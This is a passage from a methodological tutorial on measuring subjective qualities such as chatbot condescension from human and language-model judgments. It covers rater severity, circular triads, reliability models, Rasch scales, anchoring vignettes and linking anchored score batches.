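| Understanding: he thinks explaining the basics is the worst kind of condescension | 1, 2, 9, 5, 8 | 2 of 10 |

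In psychometrics, severity is how much of the concept a rater needs to see before giving a high score, so Ben's severity in the first row is low, even if he sounds harsh. Severity and compression disappear if the analyst compares each rater's scores only with that rater's other scores. If Ben scored only reply A and Ana scored only reply C, both replies would get a 3, but when each of them scores all five replies, they agree about every pair.

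When a rater compresses the scale so much that several items get the same score, the order of those items can't be recovered from the scores. This is common when people rate things that nearly everyone likes. *Scaled Paired Comparisons as an Alternative to Ratings and Rankings* (2025) reports a survey experiment on the values of liberal democracy. Comparisons took longer than ratings but gave more reliable and more valid measurements.

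Because of drift, even one rater's scores from different times can't be compared with each other. Asking Ben to compare B and C side by side solves this, since he applies the same standard to both. Language models that rate texts can also change when a developer releases a new version. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) audits essay-scoring models for this instability and for severity.

Raters may answer carelessly or understand the concept differently whether they score items or compare them. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), a critique of how developers train chatbots on human judgments, gives the example of "helpful", which may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. Each rater can answer consistently, so asking the same question again won't reveal the difference.

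### Counting circular triads

Consistency is still worth measuring, because the analyst can do it without knowing the right order. If a rater picks D over C, C over B and B over D, no order of the three replies fits all three answers. Kendall and Babington Smith called this a circular triad, and in 1940 they used the number of circular triads to measure a rater's consistency. Checking sets of three is enough to tell whether any order fits, because every longer cycle contains a circular triad, as *Transitivity in Inhomogeneous Random Tournaments* (2026) explains.

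Suppose a rater compares every pair of *n* items, without ties, and picks item *x* in *s*(*x*) of its comparisons. The number of circular triads is

*T* = *n*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)/6 − Σ *s*(*x*)(*s*(*x*) − 1)/2.

The first term counts all sets of three items. In a set without a cycle, exactly one item beats both of the others, and the sum counts these sets. Kendall's coefficient of consistency compares *T* with its largest possible value:

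*ζ* = 1 − *T*/*T*_max,

where *T*_max is *n*(*n*² − 1)/24 for an odd number of items and *n*(*n*² − 4)/24 for an even number.

Five items with win counts of 3, 3, 2, 1 and 1 form ten sets of three. Of these, 3 + 3 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 7 are consistently ordered, which leaves three circular triads. Five items can produce at most five circular triads, so the coefficient of consistency is 1 − 3/5 = 0.4.

A single slip can produce this result. If a rater judges every pair correctly except for picking A over E, the win counts are 3 for E, 3 for D, 2 for C, 1 for B and 1 for A. B, C and D then each form a circular triad with A and E. If the rater had instead confused the neighbours A and B, the coefficient would have stayed at 1, because the answers would fit an order with A and B swapped. The coefficient therefore heavily penalizes a mistake about two distant items but misses the more common mistakes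 about neighbours.

The coefficient also needs a baseline. If a rater chooses at random, a quarter of all sets of three items are circular on average. With five items, that gives 2.5 circular triads and an average coefficient of 0.5. The rater with one slip got nine of ten pairs right and still scored below this average, while about 12% of raters who choose at random would score a perfect 1. With eight items, only about one in 6,700 would, so eight items make a much better test. *From Top-Right to User-Right* (2024), a study of where people like to see labels on maps, calculates the coefficient separately for each participant, using software that also gives the number of circular triads expected from random choices.

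*Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) shows that the coefficient also depends on the number of items. If 10% of all sets of three are circular, it is 0.80 with 5 items but 0.62 with 51. When a rater has compared only a random selection of pairs, the analyst can estimate the share of circular sets from the sets whose three pairs were all compared. If raters may call two items equal, the formula has to change because more kinds of inconsistency are possible. With four items and no ties, at most two of the four sets can be circular, but *Inconsistency in the ordinal pairwise comparisons method with and without ties* (2017) shows that all four can be inconsistent when ties are allowed.

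A perfect coefficient does not mean that a ranking is stable. A judge who answers according to a new random order in each run never produces a circular triad, but the rankings differ from run to run. Pokharel and colleagues had three language models prioritize people for housing support and emergency care. Llama was always the most consistent within a run, while Qwen's rankings agreed best from one run to the next. Pokharel and colleagues also point out that the coefficient can't detect a perfectly consistent bias.

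### When a cycle means more than noise

Noise produces cycles mainly among similar items. Under Thurstone's Case V, if a rater picks the higher of two items one unit apart on the assumed scale 84% of the time, the rater's answers about A, B and C form a cycle about 16% of the time. For C, D and E, which are further apart, this happens 1.5% of the time. Noise produces cycles in both directions about equally often (7.6% and 8.0% for A, B and C).

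A rater who considers several properties at once can produce the same cycle every time. Suppose Ben notices how much a reply over-explains, how much undeserved praise it contains and how far it plays down the problem. He ranks three of the replies as follows, with the worst first:

- over-explaining: C, D, B
- undeserved praise: D, B, C
- playing down the problem: B, C, D

If he picks whichever reply is worse on more of the three properties, he picks C over D, D over B and B over C. Asking him the same three questions on another day would help distinguish this cycle from noise, because he would probably give the same answers.

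If these three orders instead come from three different raters, a majority vote gives the same cycle, although each rater is consistent. The analyst should therefore count triads for each rater before pooling answers. A cycle in the pooled answers that persists with more data rules out a single scale for the group, but it doesn't show whether the cycle comes from several properties or from disagreement among raters.

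Judgments can conflict with a single scale without forming a cycle, as in the earlier example where raters picked D over B in only 80% of comparisons. *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (2024) separates such data into a part that fits one scale and a cyclic remainder. In the example, the normal curve gives distances of 0.50 from B to C and 0.99 from C to D, which add up to 0.65 more than the direct distance of 0.84 from B to D. Spreading this excess equally over the three pairs gives a cyclic part of 0.22 per pair and adjusted distances of 0.28, 0.78 and 1.06, where the first two add up to the third.

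In the simulations of *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (2026), a test that looked at one triad at a time had limited power to detect that one scale did not fit, while a test that combined all the comparisons did much better. The triad count is best for screening individual raters, and an overall test of fit is better for judging the scale.

### Letting raters differ in reliability

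If some raters are more careless than others, the analyst can estimate each rater's reliability along with the scale. One way is to multiply the difference between two items by a precision *γ* for rater *r*:

*P*_*r*(*x*, *y*) = *F*(*γ*_*r* × (*c*(*x*) − *c*(*y*))).

A rater whose precision is close to zero answers almost at random, so the fit gives those answers little weight. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) compares versions of this idea for the Bradley-Terry and Thurstone models. As with noise that differs between prompts, the analyst must fix the unit, for example by setting the average precision to 1.

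Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons*, instead assume that each rater pays attention with probability *q* and otherwise flips a coin:

*P*_*r*(*x*, *y*) = *q*_*r* × *P*(*x*, *y*) + (1 − *q*_*r*)/2.

The two models differ most for easy pairs. Suppose one pair has a gap of 2 units of log-odds, so that a typical rater picks the higher item 88% of the time, and another has a gap of 6. A rater with a precision of 0.5 is right 73% of the time on the first pair and 95% on the second. A rater who is attentive with probability 0.6 is also right 73% of the time on the first pair, but only 80% on the second. The precision model therefore suits raters who struggle to see small differences, and the coin-flip model suits raters who click without reading. Including a few easy pairs shows which problem a rater has.

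To fit the coin-flip model, Aczel and colleagues alternate between two steps. First, they calculate the probability that each answer was attentive. If the current *q* is 0.6 and the answer has a probability of 88% under the current scale, the result is 0.6 × 0.88 / (0.6 × 0.88 + 0.2), or about 73%. For the opposite answer, it is about 26%. Second, they use these probabilities as weights to re-estimate the scale and each rater's *q*. The fit improves at every round, and prior distributions prevent extreme estimates for raters with few answers.

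They tested the method by resampling the raters in several data sets and checking how often each method found the same best item as a reference ranking. For unscreened raters of compressed images, their method found it 61% of the time, compared with 24% for an ordinary Bayesian Bradley-Terry fit and 32% for Crowd-BT, an earlier method that models rater reliability. For raters who had passed checks of their eyesight and screens, all three succeeded at least 97% of the time. In both cases, the methods' rank correlations with the reference hardly differed. Modelling reliability seems most useful when raters are unreliable and the top item matters, and it requires several raters who each make many comparisons.

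The main danger of estimating a reliability *q* for each rater is that an attentive rater with an unusual opinion looks careless, because *q* mostly measures agreement with the majority. A *q* between 0 and 1 also can't represent a rater who misread the question and reversed every answer, although those answers contain as much information as anyone's. The analyst should therefore check whether raters with a low *q* give consistent answers when questions are repeated.

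Removing inconsistent raters can also change the result. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed highly inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts, and mean ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. The excluded raters' errors had not cancelled out because they leaned in a particular direction.

### Rater thresholds and many-facet Rasch models

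Severity and compression need a different correction when raters answer in categories, such as "not", "slightly" and "very condescending". If *τ*_*rk* is rater *r*'s threshold for category *k*, the probability that the rater answers with category *k* or higher is *F*(*c*(*x*) − *τ*_*rk*). This extends the thresholds for graded comparisons to single items and gives each rater their own set.

Suppose Ana's thresholds for "slightly" and "very" condescending are 0.8 and 1.8, and Ben's are 0.3 and 3. Both place reply D at 2. With normally distributed noise that has a standard deviation of 1, Ana calls D very condescending 58% of the time, while Ben does so only 16% of the time and usually answers "slightly". Shifting both thresholds in the same direction represents a difference in severity, and widening the gap between them represents compression. *Identifying causal effects with subjective ordinal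 outcomes* (2022) mentions another variation, in which some people use the whole answer scale and others use only a few focal values.

Raters need to judge some of the same items, for the same reason that a comparison graph has to be connected.

The many-facet Rasch model uses fewer numbers. It gives each rater a single severity *α* and adds a difficulty *δ* for each question, so that raters can answer several questions about the same item. For an item with value *θ*, it predicts the log-odds of category *k* against the category just below it:

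log(*P*_*k* / *P*_*k*−1) = *θ* − *δ* − *α* − *τ*_*k*.

If a question has a difficulty of 0.5 and the step from "neutral" to "agree" has a threshold of 0.5, a rater with zero severity has log-odds of 2 − 0.5 − 0 − 0.5 = 1 for reply D, and so chooses "agree" over "neutral" 73% of the time. A rater with a severity of 1.5 does so 38% of the time. For reply C, the percentages are 50% and 18%. The log-odds for D and C differ by 1 for both raters, because severity cancels out when we compare two replies judged by the same rater.

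A single severity per rater can't represent compression, so the analyst has to check whether the model fits. Analysts in the Rasch tradition treat a poor fit as a sign of a problem with the questions, the raters or the concept, rather than as a reason to change the model. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) fits the model separately to human and language-model ratings of summaries. It checks how large the prediction errors are, whether the estimates are precise enough to tell the summaries apart, and whether raters use all five answer categories.

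### A full-scale case: hate speech

Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*, applied the model to 50,070 comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit. They wanted a continuous scale from supportive speech, through neutral comments and insults, to calls for genocide. The 11,143 raters answered ten questions about each comment, such as whether it was insulting or dehumanizing.

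Each rater judged 26 comments. Six came from a shared reference set, one at each of six levels of severity, and four raters judged each of the other 20. This overlap linked all the raters in one network. Every rater saw comments from across the scale, so none could appear lenient just because they were given only mild comments. The researchers also removed raters who gave poor-quality answers.

The resulting scores had a reliability of 94%, enough to distinguish five or six levels. The estimates of rater severity also had a reliability of 94%. These are good results, but the researchers deliberately oversampled comments at the hateful and supportive parts of the range, and reliability is usually higher when items are more spread out. High reliability also doesn't show that equal steps on the scale represent equal differences in hatefulness.

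Kennedy and colleagues point out that raters need not give the same answers in this model. Two raters with very different severities should give different answers about the same comment. Each rater does need to interpret the questions consistently. Many raters can also agree on a biased judgment.

Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) note in *Rating the Raters* that the final human version of this scale merged answer categories that did not work well, leaving five of the ten questions with only two. They had nine language models answer the original questions about up to 5,990 comments.

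A scale based only on the models' answers put the comments in nearly the same order as the human scale (a rank correlation of 0.92). But the questions on dehumanization, violence and genocide were much further apart on the models' scale than on the human one. The models' thresholds on these questions were also out of order, which means that a higher category did not consistently require a more hateful comment. The models still agreed with one another about violence (0.76 on Krippendorff's alpha, a common measure of agreement), so agreement between raters does not prove that an answer scale works.

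All nine models labelled comments as hateful more readily than the median human, but a single severity number did not describe them well. Every model rated comments about Muslims as more hateful than its overall severity would predict, and most rated comments about gay people as less hateful than predicted. Reversing the order of the questions made most models less likely to choose the more hateful categories, and this effect was significant for the four least capable models. Adjusting for average severity would not remove these differences from the scores. A scale of condescension could have the same problem if raters judged replies to beginners and experts differently.

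### Anchoring vignettes

It is harder to give raters a shared set of items when they judge something only they have experienced. For example, users might rate how condescending a chatbot has been in their own conversations. Nobody else has read those replies, so when a user gives a low rating, the analyst can't tell whether the user is lenient or the chatbot was less condescending to them.

Surveys of health have the same problem. King, Murray and colleagues (2004), in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, quote the economist Amartya Sen's observation that the state of Kerala has India's highest longevity and also its highest rate of reported illness. They have everyone rate a few short descriptions of hypothetical people, called anchoring vignettes, in the same answer categories they use for themselves. Since everyone rates the same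 vignettes, differences in the ratings reveal differences in how people use the categories.

Suppose every user also scores replies A, C and E. Ana gives them 1, 3 and 8 and gives her own chatbot 5, between C and E. Ben gives them 5, 7 and 9 and gives his chatbot 6, between A and C. Ben's raw score is higher, but he rates his chatbot as less condescending than reply C, while Ana rates hers as more condescending than C. With three vignettes, the analyst can recode each user's chatbot score as one of seven positions: below A, equal to A, between A and C, and so on up to above E.

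This correction requires two assumptions:

- Response consistency: each person uses the answer categories in the same way for themselves and for the vignettes. It fails if users are quicker to take offence at a reply to them than at the same reply to a stranger.
- Vignette equivalence: everyone sees the same level of the concept in each vignette, apart from random error. It fails if experts find the explanation in reply C patronizing and beginners find it considerate.

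The second assumption means that vignettes can correct for different uses of the answer categories but not for different understandings of the concept. If Ben ranks C above E, the vignettes don't give him and Ana a common scale, though one reversal could also be a mistake. King and colleagues usually use five to seven vignettes per question and recommend asking for the self-assessment first, then showing the vignettes in random order. *Comparing Incomparable Survey Responses* later described methods for choosing informative vignettes. More than a decade after the original proposal, Grol-Prokopczyk (2015) still thought it unclear whether vignettes worked as intended, and tested the assumptions on some of the most widely used health vignettes.

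### When scores beat rankings

*Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* (Wang and Shah, 2018) proves that keeping only the order of each rater's scores discards usable information, even when raters' scales differ in unknown ways. The proof assumes only that each rater's scores rise with an item's true value, and it lets an adversary choose how they rise.

In Wang and Shah's simplest case, two reviewers each score one of two items, assigned at random. Neither reviewer ranks the items, so a method that uses only rankings has to guess and is right half the time. Always choosing the item with the higher score isn't guaranteed to do better, because one reviewer may give higher scores to everything. Wang and Shah prove that no fixed rule can beat guessing in every case.

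A rule with some randomness can. If the two scores differ by *d*, it chooses the higher-scored item with probability (1 + *w*(*d*))/2, where *w* rises with *d* but stays below 1, for example *w*(*d*) = *d*/(1 + *d*).

Suppose Ana would give C a 3 and D a 5, while Ben would give C a 7 and D an 8. If Ana rates C and Ben rates D, the scores are 3 and 8, and the rule correctly chooses D as more condescending with probability 92%. If they swap, C gets a 7 and D gets a 5, and the rule chooses D with probability 17%. On average, the rule is right 54% of the time.

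D's score minus C's is 5 in one case and −2 in the other. The sum of these differences equals Ana's score for D minus her score for C, plus the same difference for Ben. Both terms are positive because each reviewer's scores rise with the true value. So if the difference is negative in one case, it must be positive and larger in size in the other. The average always exceeds 50% because the rule is more likely to follow a larger difference.

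The advantage can be tiny, and when reviewers are well calibrated, the rule does worse than always choosing the higher score. In one simulation, the rule's error rate was about 38% with perfectly calibrated reviewers and about 46% when one reviewer scored everything a point too high, compared with 50% for guessing. Always choosing the higher score would have made no errors in the first case and done no better than guessing in the second. Wang and Shah extend the result to rankings of many items in which each reviewer scores two of them, provided that every true order is equally likely beforehand.

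Ordinal judgments are still the better choice for most scales, since a designer would hardly want a method that overrules the higher score at random. Wang and Shah also exclude quick tasks in which workers' scores may contradict their own rankings. But the result is a good reason to keep the original scores when raters have given them carefully. It isn't a reason to use simple corrections for raters' severity, which may also be wrong. Wang and Shah cite John Langford, a program chair of a 2012 machine learning conference, who tried adjusting for differences between reviewers and "generally found it significantly harmful".

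### What a split vote can mean

Suppose raters choose D as more condescending than C in half of all answers and choose C in the other half. As with directness, this split could come from two stable camps or from raters who answer at random. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, add a third possibility, that every rater considers the replies equal or impossible to compare and chooses one only because the form requires it. Without a record of who gave each answer, no amount of data can distinguish these three explanations.

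Asking the same people again reveals the camps. Let *m* be a rater's leaning, which is the probability that the rater picks D minus the probability that they pick C. It runs from −1 to 1. The persistent component of disagreement, *τ*, is the variance of *m* between raters. (It has nothing to do with thresholds, which use the same letter.)

Two answers from a rater with leaning *m* disagree with probability (1 − *m*²)/2. Two answers from different raters disagree with probability (1 − *μ*²)/2, where *μ* is the average leaning. Averaging the first expression over raters and subtracting it from the second gives

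disagreement between raters − disagreement within raters = *τ*/2.

If different raters disagree 42% of the time and the same rater gives a different answer when asked again 12% of the time, *τ* is 2 × (0.42 − 0.12) = 0.6. Raters who disagree 42% of the time are split 70 to 30, and for that split *τ* can be at most 0.84. Most of the disagreement is therefore stable, and collecting more answers will not remove it. With 200 pairs of answers from different raters and 200 pairs from the same rater, the estimate would be about 0.6 ± 0.16.

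The repeats have to be independent for this to work. If raters remember their first answer and stick to it, the measured disagreement within raters will be too low and *τ* too high. If the true rate of disagreement within raters were 20% instead of 12%, the persistent component would be only 0.44.

Hidden ties require another remedy, which is to let raters abstain. The share who abstain is a direct estimate of how many have no answer to give. Even without abstentions, the repeats in the example limit this share to at most 24%, assuming that people without an opinion choose at random and so contradict themselves half the time. The form has to offer both "equal" and "I can't compare these" to distinguish between them.

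A large *τ* still doesn't show that the raters have different values. Saravanan and colleagues point out that a stable difference in how people interpret the task also produces a large *τ*. Their experiments are simulations of their own model, so they confirm the arithmetic but don't show how common each situation is.

Asking about three replies at once can reveal opposed camps without identifying raters. *Efficient Elicitation of Collective Disagreements* (Ouaguenouni, Garrido-Lucero and colleagues, 2026) compares two populations that rank three items. In the first, all six orders are equally common. In the second, half the people have the order *a*, *b*, *c* and half have the reverse. Every pair splits evenly in both populations. But if each person names their top item, each item gets a third of the votes in the first population, and nobody names *b* in the second. A group that answers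 at random would also produce equal thirds, so asking for the top item can expose two opposed camps but can't replace repeated questions.

### A checklist for collecting judgments

1. Define the concept with examples, and ask some raters to explain their answers. Differences in understanding are hard to find in any other way.
2. Give raters overlapping items from the whole range of the scale, as Kennedy and colleagues did.
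3. Collect enough answers from each rater to estimate reliability. Crowd-BT did noticeably worse in one data set, probably because crowdworkers there gave fewer than 40 comparisons each.
4. Have some raters compare every pair in a set of about eight items, so that circular triads are informative.
5. Repeat some questions after a delay and with the two replies in the opposite positions.
6. Ask some questions in different but equivalent wording. Answers that change with the wording may be opinions that raters made up on the spot.
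7. Offer "about equal" and "can't say" as separate answers.
8. Store the rater, the time and the original answer with every judgment. Without these, nobody can check for drift or persistent disagreement later.
9. Decide in advance which raters to exclude, and report the results with and without them.

### When to report several scales

If Ana and Ben differ only in severity, and agree about the order of the replies and the gaps between them, one scale with two sets of thresholds describes them both. When raters persistently disagree about the order or the gaps, a single scale may not describe any of them. Suppose 60% of raters find D's congratulations patronizing and put it at 3, while 40% find them kind and put it at 0.5. The average is 2, the value assumed for D so far, but no rater puts it there. With a cut-off at reply C, whose value is 1, the first group would hold D back and the second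 would send it.

The analyst should then report each group's scale and size, and the replies on which the groups differ. If the groups understand the word differently, it is better to split the concept, for instance into undeserved praise and unnecessary explanation, and collect new judgments of each. If they understand it the same way and still disagree, the designer has to choose whose scale to use or treat the groups differently.

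Fitting separate scales leaves fewer judgments for each, and an algorithm set to produce two groups will produce them even from pure noise. Before reporting two scales, the analyst should fit them to some of the raters and test them on the others. A few answers from each new rater are enough to choose the scale that fits that rater better. If the chosen scales don't predict the new raters' remaining answers better than the pooled scale does, the data support only the pooled scale.

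## Scoring new cases and anchoring the scale

Fitting a Thurstone or Bradley-Terry model gives values only to replies that raters have compared. A chatbot keeps writing new replies, so a designer who wants to check each draft for condescension needs a function that takes any text and returns a number. A model trained on comparisons can do this, but the zero and unit of its scores are arbitrary. Before setting a cut-off, the designer has to tie the scores to replies whose level of condescension is agreed.

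### From comparisons to a scorer

The input to such a model can be a list of features or the text itself. A language model turns a text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and a final layer turns the embedding into a single score. Training uses the same pairwise loss as feature-trace networks, which pushes the score of the reply that raters picked above the score of the other. Training requires both replies, but the trained model can score a single text.

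A model with a separate free value for each reply can't score a new reply, because the values of five replies imply nothing about a sixth. The missing information has to come from the scorer's structure. Suppose a simple scorer adds up points for the remarks that distinguish the five spreadsheet replies. Fitted to the assumed values, it gives 0.5 for saying that the problem is easy, 1 for explaining what a bracket is, 2 for congratulating the user on trying, and 3.5 for suggesting someone good with computers. A new reply, F, says that the problem is easy and congratulates the user on trying. It scores 0.5 + 2 = 2.5, although no rater has judged the combination. Raters might well find that each remark makes the other worse, which a scorer that only adds points can't account for.

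A neural network relies on a similar assumption less visibly, since it usually gives similar scores to texts with similar embeddings. This works only if the embeddings reflect the concept. Gurkan and Bai, in *Neural Thurstone Model*, replaced the free values of a Thurstone model with a small network that maps an embedding of each item's name to a position on the scale. They left out one item at a time, predicted its rank, and compared the results with those of an ordinary Thurstone model that had seen every item. For the order of American states from west to east, the rank correlation with the truth was 0.72 for the neural model and 0.68 for the ordinary one. For the speed of animals it was 0.54 against 0.73, and for the hardness of materials 0.12 against 0.38. The name of a state may carry more information about its location than the name of a material does about its hardness, though the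 sets of items were also small.

Gurkan and Bai then predicted the order of ten states that nobody had ranked. They got 14 of the 45 pairs the wrong way round, while a random order would get about 22 wrong. When they replaced the names with reasons GPT-4 had written for thinking a state was in the east or west, errors fell to 12.

### Holding out whole items

Testing a scorer on randomly chosen pairs can make it look much better than it is. If reply D wins 18 of its 20 training comparisons, a model can predict most of D's other comparisons by remembering that D usually wins. D's record is legitimate evidence about D, but it doesn't help the model score a reply it has never seen.

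Biologists have the same problem when they predict which drugs act on which proteins. In *Reliable evaluation and learning in multi-input biological association prediction*, Ahmadian, Paoli and Montazeri (2026) tested baselines that used only how often each drug or protein had appeared in a positive pair. With ordinary random splits, these baselines did about as well as advanced models. When the researchers balanced the test sets so that each drug and protein was in about as many positive pairs as negative ones, the baselines' performance fell close to chance, and the advanced model they tested also did much worse.

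*An integration of deep learning with feature embedding for protein–protein interaction prediction* uses a scheme by Park and Marcotte that separates test pairs by whether both items, one item or neither appeared in training. Pairs with one familiar item are still too easy. A model that has learned where the familiar item ranks, but has no information about the new one, can pick the familiar item when it ranks in the upper half of the scale and the new item otherwise. With randomly chosen items and no noise, this strategy is right 75% of the time.

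A better test compares held-out items only with each other, or checks their scores against values fitted from human comparisons. Edited versions of one reply should all be on the same side of the split, because a near copy in the training data makes a held-out reply too easy to score. Holding out 30% of the items leaves only about half the pairs (0.7 × 0.7) for training.

### Language models as scorers

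Licht and colleagues held out 100 whole texts from each of three data sets. The first contains 334 survey answers that express more or less fear of immigration, the second 935 campaign advertisements that are more or less negative, and the third 3,499 statements from congressional hearings with more or less grandstanding. Human workers had compared between 6,489 and 38,348 pairs in each set, and a Bradley-Terry fit to their judgments supplied the reference values. The researchers tested four ways of scoring the texts:

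- ask a language model for a number from 1 to 9
- average the possible numbers, weighting each by the probability the model gives it
- have the model compare pairs of texts, then fit a Bradley-Terry scale to its choices
- train a smaller model on the human comparisons

When a model is asked for a number, its answers bunch together. Llama 3.3, for example, gave most of the advertisements a 1 or an 8. Averaging the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, can recover some of the lost detail. Suppose a model gives a score of 6 a probability of 50% for each of two replies. For the first reply, it gives 7 a probability of 30% and 8 a probability of 20%. For the second, it gives 5 a probability of 30% and 4 a probability of 20%. The most likely score is 6 for both replies, but their weighted averages are 6.7 and 5.3.

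The table shows rank correlations with the reference values. The prompted model is the largest version of Qwen 2.5, with five examples in its prompt. The trained model is DeBERTa, which is roughly a hundred times smaller.

| Method | Fear of immigration | Negative advertisements | Grandstanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, comparing pairs | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.56 |
| Qwen, weighted numbers | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.66 |
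| DeBERTa, 1,000 training pairs | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| DeBERTa, 2,000 training pairs | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.73 |

Comparisons gave better results than unweighted numbers, but weighted numbers did at least as well as comparisons and cost less. So the advantage that comparisons usually have with people doesn't automatically carry over to language models. The prompted models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better. Training a small model is a good option for a designer who already has a thousand or two human comparisons. Training directly on the comparisons worked better and needed less data than fitting Bradley-Terry values first and training the model to reproduce them.

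A model can rank cases well but space its scores poorly. Without examples in the prompt, Llama 3.3 ranked the advertisements almost as well as Qwen (a rank correlation of 0.89 against 0.91), but its typical error was more than twice as large (0.29 against 0.13). Llama put nearly all its probability on one number, so weighting by probability could not spread its scores out. A designer could use either model to pick the least condescending of several drafts, but Qwen would be the better choice for weighing condescension against helpfulness.

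Even a small error means only that the scores are close to the reference values, whose spacing depends partly on the logistic curve. The reference values also contain noise. Licht and colleagues chose pairs of immigration answers that a language model and the reference values ordered very differently, and four people compared them afresh. Their combined judgment agreed more with the language model in the vast majority of cases, although two of the four had co-written the study.

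Language models can also help identify the features that make up a scale. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) describes a method in which a language model compares pairs of items and lists how they differ. The method then groups these differences into shared features and uses a statistical model to estimate each item's score on each feature, along with the judge's biases. For condescension, this might give separate scores for undeserved praise and unnecessary explanation.

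### Order without level

A model may be able to identify which of several items has the most of a property without being able to estimate how much any of them has. In *Knowing Which, Not How Much*, Attia and Chudziak (2026) asked seven language models how much eight political parties in Japan and South Korea emphasised ten policy issues. The reference answers came from a database in which trained coders had recorded the percentage of each party's manifesto devoted to each issue. The models weren't shown the manifestos, so they had to answer from what they had learned in training.

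In one version of the task, a model compared a country's four parties and picked the ones that emphasized an issue most and least. In the other, it placed a single party on a four-level scale, from "not a stated priority" (less than 1% of the manifesto) to "core priority" (10% or more). The baseline for each version is the best result from always giving the same answer.

| Task | Models | Baseline |
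|---|---|---|
| Name the party with the most emphasis | 58.1% | 22.2% |
| Name the party with the least emphasis | 48.3% | 27.8% |
| Place one party on the correct level | 22.4% | 37.9% |
| Place one party within one level | 58.8% | 80.7% |

These results exclude one issue, "economic goals", because the database uses that category only for statements that fit nowhere more specific. Parties with detailed economic plans therefore had low percentages in it, but the models confidently rated the issue a top priority for them. This kind of mismatch between the data's definition of a concept and the model's can invalidate a test of any concept, even with a good model.

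The models' placements were wrong mainly because they were too high. The models called an issue a moderate or core priority 72.2% of the time, when the correct figure was 33.7%. They also declined to answer 13.8% of the questions, but excluding these would raise their accuracy only to about 26%, still below the baseline. The placements still reflected the order of the parties. When a model's placements ranked one party alone as highest, that party was the correct one 52.8% of the time, not significantly different from the 60.0% for direct comparisons on the same cases.

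When Attia and Chudziak put the correct levels of all four parties in the prompt, placement accuracy rose to 95.6%, which shows that the models could use the four-level scale and that the scoring worked. Because the prompt already contained every answer, the result doesn't show whether a few anchors would have been enough.

The study shows that good comparisons are no evidence of good absolute judgments. This is a reason to test raters' absolute judgments separately, for example by asking them to place replies whose levels the group has already agreed on. The results don't show that people can judge only order. The models had to recall facts about documents they could not see, and the percentages rarely appear in ordinary text, whereas a person judging condescension has the reply in front of them.

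Experiments with people give better evidence for anchors. Kreis, Groß and Pachur (2024), in *Real-world estimation taps into basic numeric abilities*, describe a theory that people estimate a quantity such as a country's population from a rough idea of the possible range and the country's rank. In experiments by Brown and Siegler, which *Transfer in Learning New Vocabulary* summarises, people estimated the populations of many countries and then learned the true figures for some of them. Their estimates for the other countries improved too, and were still better four months later, when they had forgotten some of the figures. Learning a few values can therefore help people who already know roughly how items are ordered. Unlike a population, however, an anchor for condescension has no true value, so the designer and raters have to agree on one.

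### Choosing anchors

An anchor item should have a clear meaning that raters agree on. In the spreadsheet example, replies A, C and E would be suitable anchors, but D would not, because raters may disagree about its congratulations. Setting A to 0 and C to 1 fixes the scale's zero and unit. E's value then has to come from the judgments and can serve as a check.

Anchors also need to cover the range. If E were the only anchor, raters would pick it over A, B and C in more than 99% of comparisons (assuming they pick the higher of two replies one unit apart 84% of the time), which would give almost no information about how those three differ. If C were an anchor, raters would pick A over it in 16% of comparisons and B over it in 31%.

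*Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about ranking language models by comparing each one with the same opponent, or anchor. It recommends avoiding the strongest and weakest models as anchors and reporting how informative the chosen anchor was. Even the best anchor it tested produced ties on 39% of the benchmark's samples, so it also recommends comparing models directly where possible. For replies, this means using several anchors and comparing new replies with each other.

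Bussing, Howard and Lerner (2024), in *Can We Measure Legislative Complexity with LLMs?*, measured the complexity of sections of American laws using five anchor sections, chosen to range from very simple to very complex. Every comparison paired an anchor with one of 200 other sections. Human coders and GPT-4 both tended to find a section harder to understand if it had more references to existing law or a higher grade level on a standard readability formula.

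When GPT-4 compared a larger collection of sections without anchors, these relationships disappeared or reversed, even with 22,425 comparisons. Bussing and colleagues conclude that anchors are critical. But they had also allowed the sections to vary much more in length, so the lack of anchors may not be the whole explanation. Random pairs can determine a scale without anchors as long as they connect all the items. The results show that collecting more comparisons doesn't guarantee a better measurement.

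### Linking batches

Suppose raters later compare F with the three anchors, and the analyst fits this second batch separately. The new fit puts A at −1.0, C at −0.2, E at 1.8 and F at 1.4. To convert these values to the original scale, the analyst finds the straight line that takes A to 0 and E to 3.5:

original value = 1.25 × (new value + 1.0).

This puts C at 1.0, its correct score, and F at 3.0. F's condescension score is higher than the 2.5 the simple scorer predicted, so the two remarks make each other worse. The factor of 1.25 suggests that the second group of raters was noisier, because more noise makes the same gap look smaller.

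If C had landed at 1.5 instead of 1.0, the anchors' relative positions would differ between the two batches. This could be chance, or the second group might understand condescension differently. More comparisons of the anchors would help tell which. With only two anchors, the analyst would not have noticed the problem, because a straight line can always match two points. If the original judgments are still available, it is usually better to fit both batches together and keep the separate fits as a check.

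Errors in the anchors affect everything linked through them. *Propensity Score Methods for Local Test Score Equating* (2024), which studies how to compare scores from different versions of an exam, treats the score on shared questions as a measure of ability that contains some error. If that error is large, adjusting for this score does not fully remove the difference between groups.

Replies that appear in two batches can serve as anchors for estimating the shift between the batches' scales. Suppose both batches have the same unit, and each anchor's value has a standard error of 0.2 in each batch. The estimated shift then has a standard error of 0.28 with one anchor and 0.14 with four. An error in the shift moves every reply in the new batch in the same direction, so averaging over many new replies doesn't reduce it. Anchors should therefore get more comparisons than ordinary replies.

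### Combining comparisons and ratings

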